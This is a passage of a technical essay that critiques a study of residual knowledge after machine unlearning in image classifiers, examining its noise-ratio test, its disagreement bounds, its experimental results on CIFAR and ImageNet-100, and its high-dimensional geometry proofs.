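If a copy stayed within an ℓ2 distance of 0.03 from the original, its values would change by about 0.0005 (root mean square). The smallest step between values in an ordinary image file is 1/255, or about 0.004, so rounding to the nearest step would usually erase the whole change. The noise in the experiments is faint to a person, but much stronger than "perturbation norm 0.03" implies.

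The distance also grows with the size of the picture. A colour picture 224 pixels wide and high has 150,528 values, so noise with τ = 0.03 would move it a distance of about 11.6. Ratios measured at the same τ on small and large pictures are therefore based on the same noise per value but very different distances.

Even for one picture and one pair of models, the ratio depends on τ. Suppose both models' boundaries are flat, and the airplane is 0.05 from the unlearned model's boundary and 0.016 from the re-trained model's. The formula Φ(d/τ) then gives the following results.

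| Noise size τ | Unlearned model correct | Re-trained model correct | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.003 | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 94.5% | 1.06 |
| 0.02 | 99.4% | 78.8% | 1.26 |
| 0.03 | 95.2% | 70.3% | 1.35 |
| 0.05 | 84.1% | 62.6% | 1.35 |
| 0.10 | 69.1% | 56.4% | 1.23 |

Very weak noise reaches neither boundary, while very strong noise carries about half of the copies across each one, which brings the ratio back towards 1. Between these extremes, the ratio rises and falls even though the models stay the same. Real boundaries curve, so real ratios may not follow this pattern, but a ratio means little without the noise size used to measure it.

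### Why the bounds on disagreement fail

Having replaced disagreement with the ratio, Hsu and colleagues try to connect the two again. Write q for the re-trained model's chance of being right, Pr[a(x′) = y]. Their bounds are

r · q · (1 − q) ≤ Pr[m(x′) ≠ a(x′)] ≤ 1 − r · q².

The unlearned model's chance of being right is r · q, so the lower bound is this chance multiplied by the re-trained model's chance of being wrong. The upper bound is 1 minus the product of the two models' chances of being right. If the unlearned model gets 80 copies right and the re-trained model gets 50, then r = 1.6 and q = 0.5, so disagreement lies between 1.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.40 and 1 − 1.6 × 0.25 = 0.60.

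Hsu and colleagues obtain these bounds by multiplying the two models' probabilities, which is valid only if the models' answers are independent. They draw the two models independently, but that doesn't make the answers independent once the models are fixed, because both models receive the same copies. Noise that obscures the airplane's wing may well make a copy harder for both. Sending separate copies to each model would make the answers independent, but comparing labels for different pictures would no longer measure disagreement as Hsu and colleagues define it.

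Counts of 80 and 50 can give quite different results, depending on how much the correct answers overlap. The table shows the smallest and largest possible overlaps, with the independent case between them.

| Overlap of correct answers | Both right | Only unlearned model right | Only re-trained model right | Both wrong | Copies with different labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest possible | 50 | 30 | 0 | 20 | 30 to 50 |
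| As if independent | 40 | 40 | 10 | 10 | 50 to 60 |
| Smallest possible | 30 | 50 | 20 | 0 | 70 |

The ranges in the last column arise because two wrong answers may or may not be the same wrong answer. Overall, disagreement can be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.70, while the published bounds allow only 0.40 to 0.60. If p is the unlearned model's chance of being right, the limits that always hold are

|p − q| ≤ Pr[m(x′) ≠ a(x′)] ≤ min(1, 2 − p − q).

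The published lower bound fails even for a model compared with itself. Suppose the model labels 50 of 100 copies correctly. It never disagrees with itself, but the bound requires disagreement of at least 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Hsu and colleagues report zero disagreement between the re-trained model and itself at every noise level, although at the strongest noise it mislabels 26.7% of the copies of forgotten CIFAR-10 pictures. The bound would require disagreement above zero for any picture with some copies labeled correctly and others incorrectly.

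### A ratio of 1 does not mean agreement

Even if Hsu and colleagues' bounds were correct, they wouldn't support the paper's conclusion that disagreement approaches zero as the ratio approaches 1. With r = 1 and q = 0.5, the bounds allow disagreement between 0.25 and 0.75. Both bounds go to zero only if the re-trained model is also right on nearly every copy.

The ratio can equal 1 even when the two models disagree on every copy. Suppose that, out of 100 copies, the unlearned model labels only copies 1 to 50 correctly and the re-trained model labels only copies 51 to 100 correctly. The ratio is then 50/50 = 1. Yet on half of the copies, only the unlearned model is right, which is the event that the ratio is supposed to detect. The example works with two classes as well as with ten.

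The claim that r = 1 requires identical models is therefore false. Identical models do have a ratio of 1 whenever it is defined, so a ratio other than 1 shows that the two models differ. This holds even for a small sample, because both models receive the same copies and their counts can differ only if they answer at least one copy differently. But a ratio other than 1 doesn't show that unlearning failed, since a model from a perfect unlearning method and a re-trained model can also differ by chance.

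Low disagreement constrains the ratio more than the ratio constrains disagreement. If the models disagree on 5% of the copies, their success rates can't differ by more than 5 percentage points. If the re-trained model is right 80% of the time, the ratio must then be between about 0.94 and 1.06, but if it is right only 5% of the time, the ratio could be anything from 0 to 2.

It would be better to report how many copies both models label correctly, how many only the unlearned model does, how many only the retrained model does, and how many neither does. The test already produces these counts because both models label the same copies. The second count is the one of interest. Hsu and colleagues report overall disagreement separately for some methods, but that figure combines the second count with the third and with cases in which both models are wrong but give different labels.

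### Copies built by an attack

Hsu and colleagues also ran the test with FGSM and PGD, the two attacks that search for a change instead of drawing it at random. With these attacks, τ is a true limit on the change to each value. The average over 100 copies depends on the search's objective and on which model the search uses, whereas with noise it estimates how common a difference between the models is among random changes to a picture.

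Their attacks use the unlearned model's gradients and a wrong target label, such as "ship" for the airplane. In targeted mode, the PGD routine in Torchattacks lowers the loss for the target label, which should reduce the unlearned model's correct answers. The unlearned and re-trained models then classify the perturbed copies. Adversarial examples often fool other models too, but usually less reliably, so the re-trained model may lose fewer correct answers. That would lower the ratio.

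Suppose both models classify 90 of 100 noisy copies correctly, a ratio of 1. If the copies instead come from an attack built on the unlearned model, that model might get 20 right and the re-trained model 60, for a ratio of about 0.33. Building the same attack on the re-trained model might reverse the counts and give a ratio of 3, even though neither model has changed. When the attack is built on the unlearned model, we should therefore expect a ratio below 1 from two equally good models, and a value above 1 is more striking than it would be with noise.

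However, the paper's appendix makes the direction uncertain. RURK's training uses copies that the unlearned model still recognises. To find them, Hsu and colleagues choose a random wrong label and *raise* the loss for it. This moves the airplane away from "ship" and may make the correct answer more likely. If they measured the ratio the same way, the attack would tend to increase the unlearned model's correct answers, which could push the ratio above 1 simply because the search used that model.

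One of their results fits the second possibility better, though it is only suggestive. With a ten-step PGD attack on a small data set, several methods had ratios near 1 at every radius. If the attack had pushed the unlearned models towards wrong labels, they would probably have had few correct answers and ratios well below 1, unless the re-trained model made just as many errors. If it moved the pictures away from wrong labels, both models could have classified nearly every copy correctly, which would also give a ratio near 1. Without knowing which way the attack moved the pictures, it is hard to tell what an attack-based ratio above or below 1 means.

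Plain FGSM has no random start, and a CIFAR-10 airplane has only nine possible wrong labels, so a hundred runs at a given radius could produce at most nine different copies. The effective sample would then be much smaller than 100. PGD avoids this problem by using random starts.

None of these procedures searches directly for copies that the unlearned model gets right and the re-trained model gets wrong. A direct search would use both models' gradients to lower the unlearned model's loss for "airplane" while raising the re-trained model's loss for it. It could show whether such a copy exists within a given radius, but not how common such copies are. Random noise is the better test of how common they are, as long as the re-trained model is a fair reference.

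## 2025: what the test found in image classifiers

Hsu and colleagues applied the noise test to models from eleven existing unlearning methods. The average ratio was above 1 for some methods and far below 1 for others. One method had a very low average, but about one in fourteen forgotten pictures still had a ratio above 1.

### Half of one class in three collections

In each of the three main settings, the forget set is a random half of one class.

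| Setting | Training pictures | Classes | Forget set | Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small CIFAR-5 | 1,000 | 5 | 100 airplanes | ResNet-18 |
| CIFAR-10 | 40,000 | 10 | 2,000 airplanes | ResNet-18 |
| ImageNet-100 | about 130,000 | 100 | about 650 pictures of one class | ResNet-50 |

Small CIFAR-5 has 200 training pictures from each of the first five CIFAR-10 classes. ImageNet-100 consists of 100 classes from ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. ResNets are a common type of image classifier, and the number in a ResNet's name is its number of layers.

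The original and re-trained models for small CIFAR-5 both started from a network pretrained on all of CIFAR-10, so even the re-trained model may have been exposed to the forgotten airplanes. In the other two settings, both models started from random weights.

Hsu and colleagues ran three trials in each setting and averaged the usual measures, such as accuracy, over them.

### How the eleven methods work

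Three of the methods calculate new weights in a single step. *Certified removal* uses Newton's method, which estimates where the lowest point of the loss lies from its slope and curvature:

new w = w − λ · H⁻¹ · g.

Here g is the slope of the loss on the retain set, H is the curvature of that loss, and λ sets how much of the step to take. Suppose a model has one weight, w, and a loss of 2(w − 3)². At w = 5 the slope is 8 and the curvature is 4, so a full step of 8/4 = 2 moves the weight to 3, where the loss is lowest. Hsu and colleagues took a tenth of the full step and changed only the last layer, because the method suits linear models.

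*Fisher unlearning* adds random noise to the weights, with the most noise going to those that matter least for the retain set, as measured by Fisher information. The *tangent-kernel method*, or NTK, treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights, which is roughly true for tiny changes to them. This gives a formula for moving from weights that suit all of the training data to ones that suit only the retain set. All three methods need calculations with very large matrices, so Hsu and colleagues ran them only on small CIFAR-5.

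The other eight methods work on larger networks. Fine-tuning continues training on the retain set, in the hope that the influence of the forget set fades. *Noisy gradient descent* does the same but adds random noise to every update, which makes it possible to prove privacy guarantees under certain assumptions. *Gradient ascent* trains the network to raise the loss on the forget set. *NegGrad+* combines fine-tuning and gradient ascent, lowering the loss on the retain set while raising it on the forget set. Hsu and colleagues gave the forget set a weight of only 0.001.

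CF-k and EU-k are the two baselines from the 2022 interclass confusion work that change only a model's last layers. CF-k fine-tunes those layers, while EU-k resets them before training. SCRUB is the same method as in the U-LiRA tests.

*Selective synaptic dampening* (SSD) also uses Fisher information to find weights that matter far more to the forget set than to the retain set, then shrinks them without any training. On CIFAR-10, the threshold was a factor of ten. A weight 20 times as important to the forget set would shrink to a twentieth of its size, while one five times as important would not change.

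### Average ratios above and below 1

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results. The "unseen" column comes from a membership attack based on the model's confidence in the correct label for each forgotten picture.

| Model | Forget-set error | Test accuracy | Forgotten pictures judged "unseen" | Average ratio under noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 9.47% | 93.30% | 22.50% | 1 by definition |
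| Original | 0.00% | 94.76% | 0.07% | above 1 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.00% | 94.29% | 0.10% | above 1 |
| CF-k | 0.00% | 94.38% | 0.42% | above 1 |
| EU-k | 1.12% | 92.97% | 0.87% | falls as noise grows |
| Noisy gradient descent | 10.67% | 90.70% | 3.70% | falls as noise grows |
| SCRUB | 12.45% | 92.70% | 7.10% | falls as noise grows |
| NegGrad+ | 14.00% | 92.02% | 18.18% | falls as noise grows |
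| Gradient ascent | 61.37% | 85.98% | 0.00% | below 1, even without noise |
| SSD | 66.45% | 88.59% | 5.12% | below 1, even without noise |

Plain fine-tuning and CF-k left ratios about as high as the original model's. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to neither method using the forget set. That can't be the whole explanation, because noisy gradient descent and EU-k don't use it either, and their ratios fell. It seems more important that the first two methods hardly changed the model. Hsu and colleagues average each model's distance from the re-trained one over four measures: accuracy on the retain, forget and test sets, and the result of the membership attack. The distance was 8.34 points for the original model, 8.22 for plain fine-tuning and 8.16 for CF-k.

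These two failures were visible without noise, because both models labeled every forgotten picture correctly, while the re-trained model mislabeled almost a tenth of them.

The same is true of gradient ascent and SSD at the other extreme. Without noise, all 100 copies of a picture are identical, so an average ratio below 1 only means that the unlearned model fails on pictures that the re-trained model gets right. Dividing the unlearned model's overall success rate by the re-trained model's gives about 0.43 for gradient ascent and 0.37 for SSD. Hsu and colleagues call this over-unlearning, and the lower test accuracy suggests that both methods also damaged the model more generally.

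The membership attack is unreliable here, so other tests are needed. It classified only 22.5% of the forgotten pictures as unseen by the re-trained model, which was trained on none of them. It classified none of them as unseen by the gradient ascent model, although that model mislabeled most of them.

According to Hsu and colleagues, EU-k leaves traces of the forget set in the earlier layers, which it doesn't change. They think noise explains why noisy gradient descent had lower ratios than plain fine-tuning. NegGrad+ came closest to the re-trained model of the existing methods, with an average distance of 2.71 points. But it needed only one pass through the forget set to relearn it, while the re-trained model needed about 17. Hsu and colleagues take this as a sign that NegGrad+ still held some of the information.

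On small CIFAR-5, the tangent-kernel method's forget-set error was 7.00%, close to the re-trained model's 8.33%, and no other existing method had a smaller average distance (3.23 points). But its ratio stayed above 1. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to the straight-line approximation, which ignores how the network's output curves as the weights change. They present the result as evidence that the noise test detects what other measures miss. This evidence is fairly weak, because the membership attack also separated the two models, classifying 16% of the forgotten pictures as unseen for the tangent-kernel method and 27% for the re-trained model.

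A method's ratio also depends on the setting. Plain fine-tuning left the forget-set error at zero on CIFAR-10, but on small CIFAR-5 it raised that error to 22.67% and cut test accuracy from 95.37% to 76.83%. This is strange, since fine-tuning only continues training on pictures the model has already seen, and it may reflect badly chosen training settings. On small CIFAR-5, seven of the eleven methods had a higher forget-set error than the re-trained model, which implies a ratio below 1 without noise. Hsu and colleagues report that most methods had ratios above 1 there, so either the ratio rose with noise for some of the seven, or the plotted models differed from the averages over three trials.

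### Individual pictures behind a low average

On unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, noisy gradient descent comes closest to matching the re-trained model, with a forget-set error of 10.67% against 9.47%. The two models behave very differently when noise is added to the pictures.

The next table compares their errors on noisy copies of the forgotten pictures. The overall ratio is one model's success rate on all copies divided by the other's, which differs slightly from the average of the ratios for individual pictures. The last column gives the share of forgotten pictures whose own ratio is above 1.

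| Noise size τ | Error, original model | Error, re-trained model | Error, noisy gradient descent | Overall ratio, noisy gradient descent | Pictures with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0% | 10.2% | 13.6% | 0.96 | 0.00% |
| 0.006 | 0.0% | 11.5% | 17.5% | 0.93 | 5.25% |
| 0.013 | 0.6% | 14.8% | 50.1% | 0.59 | 8.50% |
| 0.019 | 3.5% | 18.3% | 74.2% | 0.32 | 9.30% |
| 0.025 | 9.0% | 22.5% | 85.4% | 0.19 | 8.10% |
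| 0.031 | 16.6% | 26.7% | 90.9% | 0.12 | 6.95% |

At the strongest noise, the unlearned model mislabels 91% of the copies and the re-trained model 27%. Yet 139 of the 2,000 forgotten pictures have a ratio above 1. The average ratio can be well below 1 even when some pictures are above it. For example, if 93 of 100 pictures have a ratio of 0.05 and the other seven have a ratio of 1.5, the average is 0.15.

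The unlearned model might still label nearly all copies of those 139 pictures correctly. That is arithmetically possible, because 139 such pictures would account for about 7 of the 9.1 percentage points of copies it gets right. Or both models might fail on almost every copy, with the unlearned model getting three right and the re-trained model one. The first case would be much more worrying, but the share counts both equally. It also counts a picture for which the unlearned model gets 100 copies right and the re-trained model 99, which probably matters most when the noise is weak.

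The first row shows zero apparently because Hsu and colleagues left undefined ratios out of the count. Without noise, the two models gave different labels to 18.4% of the forgotten pictures. Given their error rates of 13.6% and 10.2%, the unlearned model alone must have been right on at least 4.8% of the pictures, or 96 of them. For each of these, the ratio is 100 divided by 0. If they did leave these out, the published shares exclude the clearest cases, in which the re-trained model fails on every copy.

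This inference is less certain because the last column and the error rates may come from different models. The three trials that average 10.67% error vary too little for any of them to have reached 13.6%. Still, if two networks each misclassify about 10% of 2,000 pictures, the unlearned one almost certainly gets some right that the other gets wrong.

Hsu and colleagues report a margin of 2.79 points for the 8.5% share. That matches the sampling error for 100 pictures, while the error for 2,000 would be about 0.6 points. Neither figure includes the variation between training runs, which could be larger.

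It is also unclear whether noisy gradient descent made the model worse on the forgotten airplanes in particular. The original model mislabels only 16.6% of the noisiest copies, so a rise to 91% looks like a general weakness to noise. Hsu and colleagues don't report results for the same test on airplanes from the test set, which would show whether the weakness is general.

The small CIFAR-5 results for the tangent-kernel method are different, because there the average and the individual pictures point the same way.

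| Noise size τ | Error, re-trained model | Error, tangent-kernel method | Overall ratio | Pictures with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.0% | 7.0% | 1.07 | 0% |
| 0.013 | 15.0% | 9.9% | 1.06 | 11% |
| 0.019 | 18.6% | 13.3% | 1.06 | 26% |
| 0.031 | 31.2% | 21.2% | 1.15 | 48% |

Up to a noise size of 0.019, the overall ratio barely changes. The unlearned model's lead on noisy copies is about the same as its lead on the unaltered pictures, even as the share of pictures with a ratio above 1 rises to 26%. Only stronger noise widens this lead. The comparison also favors the unlearned model, because this re-trained model mislabeled 13 of the 100 forgotten pictures, compared with an average of 8.33 over the three trials.

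In the same experiment, Fisher unlearning's overall ratio fell from 1.05 on the unaltered pictures to 0.77 at the strongest noise. It mislabeled 9% of the unaltered pictures, fewer than the re-trained model did, but 46.8% of the copies at the strongest noise. Testing at only one noise size could therefore have put the method in either group, above 1 or below it.

### Results with FGSM and PGD

On small CIFAR-5, copies built with FGSM gave much the same picture as noise, with most methods above 1.

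Ten-step PGD found residual knowledge in fewer methods than random noise did, although PGD is usually the stronger attack. The tangent-kernel method, noisy gradient descent and SCRUB still had ratios above 1, while plain fine-tuning, gradient ascent, NegGrad+, EU-k, CF-k and SSD stayed near 1 at every radius.

Those ratios near 1 are not reassuring. On small CIFAR-5, CF-k mislabeled 0.33% of the unaltered forgotten pictures and gradient ascent mislabeled 40.67%, compared with 8.33% for the re-trained model. It seems unlikely that both forgot correctly. Hsu and colleagues report that SSD's ratio stayed at exactly 1, but acknowledge that SSD was further from the re-trained model on the usual measures.

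For CIFAR-10, the researchers discuss the two attacks only in relation to their own repair, which kept the ratio near 1 at small radii and below 1 at larger ones.

The choice of network matters too. In a side experiment on small CIFAR-5 with VGG-11, an older and simpler design, the model unlearned with noisy gradient descent mislabeled only 3% of the forgotten pictures, while the re-trained model mislabeled 15%. The ratio of their success rates, 97% to 85%, is about 1.14 with no noise added to the pictures. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the same method had an overall ratio of 0.96 without added noise, so its ratio can be above or below 1.

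### ImageNet-100 and a curve that does not fit

On ImageNet-100, Hsu and colleagues compared three existing methods.

| Model | Forget-set error | Test accuracy | Success rate on forgotten pictures divided by the re-trained model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Re-trained | 12.62% | 68.44% | 1 |
| Original | 3.59% | 72.67% | 1.10 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 6.26% | 74.44% | 1.07 |
| NegGrad+ | 40.67% | 73.53% | 0.68 |
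| SSD | 90.15% | 71.81% | 0.11 |

The last column follows from the forget-set errors and involves no noise. It agrees with what Hsu and colleagues report, that plain fine-tuning kept information about the forget set and NegGrad+ reduced the ratio much further.

However, the result for plain fine-tuning may have little to do with the forgotten pictures. The fine-tuned model was 6.4 percentage points more accurate than the re-trained model on the forget set, but it was also 6.0 points more accurate on the test set, so it was a better classifier overall. On CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning led by 9.5 points on the forget set and only 1 point on the test set, which is much better evidence of a trace. The comparison is rough because the test sets cover every class and the forget sets only one.

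Hsu and colleagues' account of SSD is harder to accept. They say that SSD failed to fully suppress the parts of the network related to the forget set, and suggest that this happened because networks such as ResNet-50 are large. But a model that mislabels 90% of the forgotten pictures can't have an average ratio above 1 when there is no noise, because each defined ratio is then either 0 or 1, and the average is at most about 0.11. The error varied a lot between the three trials, with a standard deviation of 13.92 points, but even the lowest of three values with that mean and spread would be about 70%, and the ratio in that trial would be only about 0.34.

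The axis labels in the figure seem to put SSD between 1.125 and 1.150. If the labels are ten times too large, the true values are 0.1125 to 0.1150, which match the error rate almost exactly. SSD would then have over-unlearned on ImageNet-100 as it did on CIFAR-10, and there would be no failure to attribute to the size of the network.

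## Is disagreement near forgotten examples unavoidable?

In the experiments, some unlearning methods left clear residual knowledge and others left little. Hsu and colleagues also make a theoretical claim that residual knowledge is inevitable for every method when inputs have many dimensions, even if the method satisfies (ε, δ)-unlearning, which limits how far the distributions of unlearned and re-trained models can differ. If they were right, proving that a method meets this guarantee would not rule out residual knowledge.

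The proof doesn't work. But it starts from a correct and rather surprising fact about spheres, and a weaker claim about unlearning guarantees survives.

### Most of a high-dimensional sphere is close to its equator

If the northern hemisphere of a globe with a radius of 1 is painted and the paint extends 0.03 past the equator, it covers 51.5% of the surface. On a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 picture, a painted hemisphere extended by the same distance covers about 95%.

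A point on that sphere has 3,072 coordinates whose squares add up to 1, so a typical coordinate has a size of about 1/√3072, or 0.018. Height above the equator is one of these coordinates. For a random point, it closely follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.018. Extending the paint by 0.03 therefore takes it 1.66 standard deviations past the equator, so that it covers about 95% of the sphere. With 150,528 coordinates, as in a larger photograph, 0.03 would be 11.6 standard deviations.

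The region doesn't have to be a hemisphere. According to the *isoperimetric inequality*, a hemisphere grows the least of all regions that cover half of the sphere. A region made of thousands of scattered fragments would grow at least as much. Proofs usually use a simpler lower bound on the share that the widened region covers:

1 − √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2),

where d is the number of dimensions and τ is the distance by which the region widens. For d = 3,072 and τ = 0.03, this gives 1 − 0.627 × 0.251, or 84%. The true minimum is the hemisphere's 95%, so the bound is safe but a little loose.

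### The earlier argument about adversarial examples

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, used this fact to study a single classifier. Suppose the classifier labels at most half of the sphere "airplane". The rest covers at least half, so if we widen it by 0.03, it covers at least 84%. Therefore, at most 16% of the sphere is labeled "airplane" and lies more than 0.03 from every point with another label.

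This is a statement about the sphere's surface, and airplane pictures might be crowded into the safe part. Shafahi and colleagues account for this with a factor V, the highest density of airplane pictures anywhere on the sphere relative to an even spread. A random airplane is then either misclassified or within τ of a misclassified point with a probability of at least

1 − V · √(π/8) · exp(−(d − 1)τ²/2).

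If airplanes are spread evenly over the whole sphere, V = 1 and the probability is at least 84%. If they are spread evenly over a tenth of it, V = 10 and the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. At this size and distance, the bound is only informative when V is below about 6.4.

Hsu and colleagues apply the same geometry to a pair of models, replacing the "airplane" region with the region where the unlearned and re-trained models agree. As before, they conclude that either the point itself or a nearby one has the unwanted property. Their result has the same constant, √(π/8), but lacks the factor V.

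### What the two propositions claim

Proposition 1 concerns attacks. Let g(h) be the altered copy of a fixed picture that an attack produces when someone builds it on model h. Suppose the unlearned model m and the re-trained model a come from distributions that satisfy (ε, δ)-unlearning. Hsu and colleagues claim that, with probability 2δ/(1 − e^−ε), every set S of possible pictures satisfies one of these inequalities:

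Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≤ e^−2ε · Pr[g(a) ∈ S], or

Pr[g(m) ∈ S] ≥ e^2ε · Pr[g(a) ∈ S].

With that probability, then, attacks on the two kinds of model would give noticeably different results.

Proposition 2 concerns disagreement. It takes a point x on the sphere and assumes that the two models agree on at most half of the sphere. Hsu and colleagues claim that the models then disagree at x, or at some point within τ of it, with a probability of at least

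[2δ/(1 − e^−ε)] · {1 − O[√(π/8) · exp(−2ε − (d − 1)τ²/2)]}.

The O hides an unspecified constant. If that constant is 1, then for d = 3,072, τ = 0.03, ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the part in braces is about 0.98, but the factor in front is only about 0.00003. The guaranteed probability of disagreement is therefore about 3 in 100,000, which seems too low to call disagreement inevitable.

Adding dimensions barely raises the guarantee in this example. The dimension affects only the part in braces, which can't exceed 1, so the guarantee never goes above 3.2 in 100,000. Yet according to the paper's abstract, residual knowledge is inevitable "in high-dimensional settings".

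Its dependence on ε is stranger still. The next table keeps the other values fixed.

| ε | Guaranteed probability of disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 170 in 100,000 |
| 0.1 | 18 in 100,000 |
| 1 | 3.1 in 100,000 |
| 10 | 2.0 in 100,000 |

In the table, a smaller ε guarantees more disagreement, though one would expect it to allow less because it requires the two distributions to be more alike. If δ is zero, the formula does not guarantee any disagreement, however large ε is.

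Hsu and colleagues consider perfect unlearning, where ε and δ are both zero, and argue that the formula then gives zero, as it should. In a footnote, they set δ = kε for some constant k and let ε shrink to zero. But the limit of 2kε/(1 − e^−ε) is 2k, and they give it as 0. If δ is always a tenth of ε, the first factor approaches 0.2 as ε shrinks to zero.

### Where the proof goes wrong

These odd results arise because (ε, δ)-unlearning only sets an upper limit on the difference between two distributions. Two identical distributions satisfy the definition for every ε and δ, so no one can prove from the definition alone that the distributions must differ.

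Proposition 1 fails when the two models come from the same distribution. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, the proposition implies that the attack results differ by a factor of at least e², or about 7.4, with a probability of 0.2/0.632, or about 32%. But if the distributions are identical, Pr[g(m) ∈ S] and Pr[g(a) ∈ S] are equal for every set S.

An even simpler objection shows that Proposition 1, as written, is false for all distributions whenever ε and δ are both above zero. Let S be the set of all possible pictures. Both probabilities are 1, because the attack always produces some picture, so their ratio is also 1, which is neither below e^−2 nor above e².

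The mistake seems to come from a lemma that is itself correct. Kasiviswanathan and Smith (2008) had already proved it for private data analysis in *On the 'Semantics' of Differential Privacy*. Under the lemma, the probabilities that two distributions give to each outcome are within a factor of e^2ε of each other, except on a set of outcomes whose total probability is *at most* 2δ/(1 − e^−ε).

Hsu and colleagues state the lemma correctly in their appendix, though the last line of their proof reverses an inequality. They then treat the lemma's upper bound on the probability of the bad outcomes as a lower bound. This is like learning that at most 5% of a factory's light bulbs are faulty and concluding that 5% of them are.

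Proposition 1 also conflicts with a property the paper mentions just before it. If two distributions are (ε, δ)-indistinguishable, then applying any function to both gives results that are also indistinguishable, with the same ε and δ. Running an attack on a model is such a function, so the results of attacks on unlearned and re-trained models must stay within the same limits as the models.

The proof of Proposition 2 repeats the reversal and adds another error. Hsu and colleagues want a lower bound on the chance that the two models label x differently. They separate pairs of models with identical weights, which can't disagree, from pairs with different weights. They then treat the chance of disagreement in the second group as 1, which amounts to assuming that any two networks with different weights label x differently.

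Two training runs practically never end with the same weights, but the resulting networks can still agree on most test pictures. If each network labels 94% of them correctly, both must be right, and therefore agree, on at least 88%.

The missing factor V is also a problem. Shafahi and colleagues need it to convert a share of the sphere into a share of pictures. Hsu and colleagues replace it with the probability that the two randomly drawn models agree at a point, taken at the point where that probability is highest. This number doesn't depend on where the pictures lie, so multiplying it by an area doesn't give the chance of drawing a safe picture.

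Hsu and colleagues do not appear to have corrected any of this. The preprint's history lists only the original version of 29 January 2026, and they still describe residual knowledge as inevitable in their published NeurIPS abstract. There also seems to be no published reply to the proof.

### Do the models disagree on half of the sphere?

Without the faulty steps, the argument still shows that if any two classifiers disagree on at least half of the sphere, at least 84% of the sphere is within 0.03 of a point where they disagree. This follows from assuming that much disagreement, and it holds for any ε and δ, whether or not either classifier has undergone unlearning.

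Hsu and colleagues defend that assumption in a footnote, saying it "can be easily satisfied" with more than two classes. This is a good argument for the similar assumption in the earlier work on adversarial examples, since at most one class can cover more than half of the sphere and every other class meets the condition. But the argument fails for agreement, because two models with ten classes can agree everywhere. They would agree only 10% of the time if both guessed at random, which trained models don't do.

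The assumption also rules out the best possible result of unlearning, which is a model identical to the re-trained one. Two identical models would agree on the whole sphere, so the proposition wouldn't apply to them.

The geometric argument also works for regions smaller than half of the sphere, because they grow quickly too. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) had already used this to link a classifier's small error rate to its vulnerability to small changes. For two models on a sphere in 3,072 dimensions, the same reasoning gives the following minimums.

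| Share of the sphere where the models disagree | Share within 0.03 of a disagreement |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 8% |
| 1% | 25% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 95% |

This is probably the best repair of Proposition 2. It starts from an amount of disagreement that a researcher could measure, and disagreement on even 1% of the sphere puts a quarter of the sphere near a disagreement. But it applies to points spread evenly over a sphere, and photographs are not distributed that way.

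### From the sphere to real pictures

A random point on the sphere looks like television static. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph usually have similar colours, so photographs occupy a tiny, unusual part of the space. V could therefore be enormous, and nobody knows its value for real photographs.

Distances on the unit sphere also have to be converted to distances in the original pictures. A plain grey picture with all 3,072 values at 0.5 has a length of about 27.7. Shrinking it to length 1 shrinks distances by the same factor, so moving 0.03 on the sphere corresponds to moving about 0.83 in the original picture. Proposition 2 also covers the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the largest change to any value, but the comparison fails for that norm because a typical value on the unit sphere is only 0.018. A limit of 0.03 per value is therefore enough to erase most of the picture.

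Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that the sphere is a strong assumption, but note that a similar inequality holds for a cube, which suits images better because every pixel value lies between 0 and 1. Shafahi and colleagues worked out the cube case and found that the result depends heavily on the norm used to measure distance. If a region fills half of the cube and we widen it by 0.83 in straight-line distance, it fills at least 98%. If we instead allow each value to change by up to 0.03, the region is guaranteed to fill only 53%, whatever the number of dimensions.

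The second guarantee can't be much better. For example, if the region contains every picture whose first value is below 0.5, the other 3,071 values don't affect whether a picture is in it. Changes of up to 0.03 therefore expand the region only to pictures whose first value is below 0.53, which fill 53% of the cube.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested whether high dimension itself makes classifiers easy to fool. They enlarged pictures of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. Doubling the width and height quadruples the number of dimensions, but it doubles both the distance needed to fool the best possible classifier and the picture's length as a vector, so the distance relative to that length stays the same. The enlarged digits had 3,136 dimensions, slightly more than CIFAR-10's 3,072, yet classifiers for CIFAR-10 were far easier to fool. Shafahi and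 colleagues attribute the difference to the greater variety of CIFAR-10's pictures.

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tested the geometry on real pictures. They searched for regions that hold a given share of a collection's pictures and gain as few more as possible when widened. One region held 5.14% of CIFAR-10's test pictures, and widening it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49 raised this to only 5.83%. If the pictures were spread evenly over a sphere, every region of that size would grow to at least about 26%, when the distance is converted using the length of the grey picture. In another test, which let each value change by up to 8/255 (about 0.03), a region grew from 5.94% to 18.13%.

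So the rule for spheres fails for small regions of real photographs. The CIFAR-10 regions that Mahloujifar and colleagues studied held roughly 5% or 14% of the pictures, so their results don't show whether the rule also fails for regions that hold half of them. Their method also estimates growth from a limited number of pictures. Even so, *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) treats it as unknown whether natural images follow such a rule, and concludes from this line of work that the geometry explains only a small part of classifiers' vulnerability.

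Later theory fits this view. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a classifier can resist small changes only if the pictures of at least one class are packed into a small part of the space. Real photographs may well meet that condition. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) adapts the argument from spheres to networks with random weights, using a related inequality for rotations. But an unlearned model has trained weights, so that result doesn't support Proposition 2.

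### What certified unlearning does guarantee

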